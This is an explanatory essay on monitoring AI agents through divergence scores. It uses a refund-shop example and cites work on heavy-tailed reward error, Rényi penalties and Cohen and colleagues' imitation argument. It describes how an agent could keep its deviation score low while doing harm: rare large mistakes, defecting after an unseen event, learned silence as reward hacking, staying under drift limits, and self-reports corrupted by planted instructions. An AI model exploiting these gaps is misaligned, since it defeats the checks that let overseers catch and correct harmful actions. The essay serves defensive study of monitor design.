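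Kwa and colleagues write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the real value of an answer and *X* is the error. The score is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. If the error makes the score heavy-tailed while real value is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, yet their answers are no better than the original model's.

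The proof raises the probability of extreme scores to about *c*/*t*. This adds about *c* to the average, while the divergence shrinks as *t* increases. The argument works for any heavy-tailed quantity, so it also applies to losses. Imagine that the shop had set no limit on payments, and that a trusted agent would make a mistaken payment of *t* dollars with probability 1/*t*². A second agent makes the same mistake with probability 10/*t* and is otherwise identical:

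| Mistaken payment | Probability, trusted agent | Probability, second agent | Expected loss per task, second agent | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | $10 | 0.082 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 | 0.011 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | 0.0013 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $10 | 0.00015 |

The expected loss is the same in every row, but the divergence falls almost to zero down the table. If the trusted agent's distribution had a light tail, with probability falling by a factor of *e* for every extra $100, the divergence would instead rise from 0.04 in the first row to 0.10 in the last. In the last row, a monitor that recorded 10,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of never recording the mistake.

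This result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling, the larger model, would overrate. A policy that used the best example they found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, too little to justify its divergence of 13.35 nats. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

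"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of real value, real value grows without limit as the penalty on deviation is relaxed. The paper suggests that independence fails in practice. An earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that too much optimisation lowered real value, which should not happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent.

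For the shop, the simplest protection is a limit on payments. With a maximum loss of $200 per refund and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the expected loss per refund can rise by at most $20. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, but warn that bounding can cause another problem. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no reason to prevent larger losses. The shop's limit avoids this because it restricts the payments themselves, not how they are measured.

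### A stricter divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply that the fault lies in the choice of KL divergence. They propose the Rényi divergence, which for an order *a* above 1 is

- *D*ₐ(*P*‖*Q*) = ln(Σ *P*(*x*)ᵃ *Q*(*x*)¹⁻ᵃ)/(*a* − 1)

Raising the ratio between the two probabilities to a power makes large ratios count for much more. In all four rows of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6, so an agent could not hide the million-dollar mistake by making it rarer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains that the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to order 2, also heavily penalises actions that used to be rare. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for many heavy-tailed distributions,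 but their proof does not cover power laws like the one in the table.

In their main experiment, they trained a small language model on scores from one reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. They made the scores artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed as training continued, whereas with Rényi penalties they levelled off. Another test, in which the language model searched for meaningless text that a reward model would overrate, gave a similar pattern.

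Both tests used a reward model rather than people to judge quality. All the penalties also had the same coefficient, and the Rényi divergence between two policies is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may simply come from a stronger penalty.

The reply also helps developers more than it helps monitors. During training, developers can read the exact probability that each model assigns to an answer. A monitor outside the agent usually has only a record of the agent's past actions, so actions the agent has not yet taken cannot inform the monitor's estimate of either divergence.

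### Close to an imitation, far from the original

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the other requirement, that the reference policy is the trusted one. In practice, the reference policy is often a model trained to imitate trusted people, and a policy can be close to that model but far from the people it imitates.

Suppose staff never send customer records outside the company, but a model trained to imitate them gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence of the staff from the model is only 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the staff, because it can take an action that they never take.

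A reward-seeking agent can make much more of this gap. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect, so that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are unacceptable. They also assume an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the staff's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Their argument goes like this:

1. For any program that imitates the staff, there is another that does the same until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues maximum reward.
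2. The two programs agree on everything so far, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
3. If the second program needs Δ extra bits of code, the imitator must give such programs at least 2^−Δ of its total weight.
4. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues the reward therefore has a divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

The limit applies to the agent's whole remaining lifetime. If Δ is 100, the average divergence over a million later actions is at most 0.0001 bits per action. Simple events and simple reward functions need little code, so they lower the limit. More training data helps extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not yet happened.

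Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward when the student, played by another copy of the model, gave replies that sounded positive. The divergence budget was 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, which the reward function rated as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added very little.

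GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcript to the agent's in 85 percent of pairs with the smaller divergence budget and 89 percent with the larger. Longer conversations with the same total budget had an equal or higher share of empty replies, even though their average divergence per token was lower. A monitor that averages divergence over every step can therefore miss a harmful switch early in a task, a problem avoided by summing the divergence over the task instead.

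The experiment supports the idea that an agent can keep its deviation score low while exploiting simple behaviour that its imitator has not ruled out, but it does not confirm the whole theory. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, silence is not an attempt to escape control, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of their seven training runs because the agent had learned too little.

A monitor can also give a low score to an action that never occurred in its baseline. Suppose a baseline of 100 tool calls contains no use of a tool that exports customer records. To keep the KL divergence finite, the designer adds one imaginary call for each of four tools. The expected rate of exports is then 1 in 104 calls, and an agent that exports records at that rate causes no deviation on that tool.

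Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that uses several plausible models of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If one of the models is correct, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people. When the models differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. Nobody can yet compute this for a large model, but the shop could apply the principle by sending staff any task unlike those in the baseline, instead of treating missing data as only mildly surprising.

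In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suggested checking behaviour at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. For example, a teacher who never speaks would look strange in a summary. This might catch odd behaviour that gets a low deviation score, though nobody in the discussion had tested it.

### When the score becomes a target

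These results involve a system optimised to raise a number. The shop also optimises for a number if it trains its agent to keep the deviation score low, or keeps whichever version causes the fewest alarms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that a measure can be accurate on average and still mislead, because optimisation concentrates on the cases that the measure overrates.

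Selection alone can make a low score misleading. Suppose a shop compares 100 versions of its agent and picks the one with the lowest score. Each score is the sum of the version's real faultiness and an independent measurement error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score is expected to be about 3.5 below average, but only half of that gap reflects lower faultiness. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the gap does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed and real quality has much thinner tails, the real improvement shrinks to zero as selection gets stricter.

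Training an agent to lower its score can make the score even less reliable, because the agent can learn to do so without behaving more safely. If the shop penalises refused requests, refusals would fall to zero if the agent stopped asking for other customers' records, but also if it learned to get them through a search tool that never refuses.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) discusses partial remedies. One converts the reward into a probability between 0 and 1, which prevents a few extreme scores from dominating training. Another combines several reward models, although errors that they share can persist. For a monitor, the most useful precaution is to keep some axes out of training and selection. If scores improve on the axes used in training but stay the same or get worse on the others, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the monitor.

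### When the system measures itself

When a system computes its own deviation score, the fault that makes it deviate can also make the score too low. A robot that times its tasks with a slow clock can record late tasks as on time. A refund agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions may leave the attacker's requests out of its report.

An independent monitor can be less accurate than a working self-monitor and still detect more faults. If a self-monitor detects 95 percent of faults when it is working, but 30 percent of faults disable it, it detects only 67 percent overall, fewer than an outside monitor that detects 80 percent regardless. If the two monitors' misses are unrelated, together they detect 93 percent, which is a reason to keep both. The agent can report a planned action before any outside record of it exists, and the outside monitor covers faults that corrupt the agent's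 report. A missing report should count as an alarm, because a failed self-monitor may otherwise look like a score of zero.

A monitor that runs on separate hardware can still make the same mistakes as the system it monitors. If both use the same language model, the monitor may misread a planted instruction exactly as the system did. Records from an independent source help more than a second reading of the same text.

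A monitor can also cause the harm. In Marín and Chaudhary's credit scenario, the gap in block rates grows because RiskGate's own threshold learner settles on a boundary that treats the minority group worse. Between operations 50 and 300, the safety value, which measures drift, falls only from 0.965 to 0.960. The stability value, which is meant to reveal problems in the learner, stays at 0.833. It measures whether the learner's results fluctuate and how often its thresholds change, so it misses an unfair threshold that is applied steadily. Only the direct comparison of outcomes between groups reveals the problem.

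### High scores for good behaviour

Conversely, a high score is not always evidence of harm. An improved refund agent might need only 8 calls and 20,000 tokens per task and never request access it does not have. Its z-scores would be −3, −3 and −2, and its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 14.0. This is above the limit of 11.3 and close to the 16.0 of case C, the possible attack on customer records.

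If the shop ignores deviations that look like improvements, such as fewer calls and tokens, it could miss an agent that has stopped checking the refund policy. People cannot tell from the score whether the agent has become more efficient or skipped a step. Unusually good readings should therefore lead someone to check whether the refunds were correct, rather than trigger an automatic restriction.

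*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports results from training policies with and without a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from the original model. With an ordinary reward model, the policy trained without the penalty did much worse. With a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the policy trained without it did better. The penalty therefore helped when the reward was unreliable but made the policy worse when the reward was more reliable.

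Commenters on Cohen and colleagues' work raised the same objection. People might happily reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would have taken, and a rule against unfamiliar steps would prevent the cure. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit what a superhuman system achieves. This limit hardly matters for a refund agent, because the shop wants routine work, but it matters much more for a system meant to find solutions that people have missed.

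### One layer, and no list of harms

Defenders of deviation monitoring reply that the score need not catch everything, because it is only one layer of protection. They add that it can respond to a failure that nobody predicted, because it does not require a list of possible harms.

Marín and Chaudhary concede that an attacker who understands the drift check could stay just below its limit. The check groups actions by tool and customer tier, so it cannot detect changes in payment amounts or recipients. They rely on other parts of RiskGate, such as the rule that blocked the fifth $4,800 transfer, to catch what the check misses.

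But the rule against splitting a large payment into small ones exists because somebody had already thought of that tactic. The example supports using several layers, although the one that worked was a list of known harms. The score needs no such list, but it still depends on someone choosing the right axes in advance.

Marín and Chaudhary also compared RiskGate with eleven failures that another team had documented in a live test of AI agents. They rate its coverage as high for only two, partial for eight and low for one. The two high ratings are for exhausted resources and denial of service, which disturb the system in obvious ways. These ratings are the designers' own judgements from reading the cases, not test results.

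Even a weak layer can be worth having if it catches attacks that the other layers miss. If the shop's rules stop 90 of 100 attacks and the score catches 3 of the remaining 10, the score prevents 30% of the attacks that would have succeeded. A score that catches 80 of the 100 prevents no additional attacks if the rules already stop all 80. The shop should therefore test the score on attacks that get past its rules.
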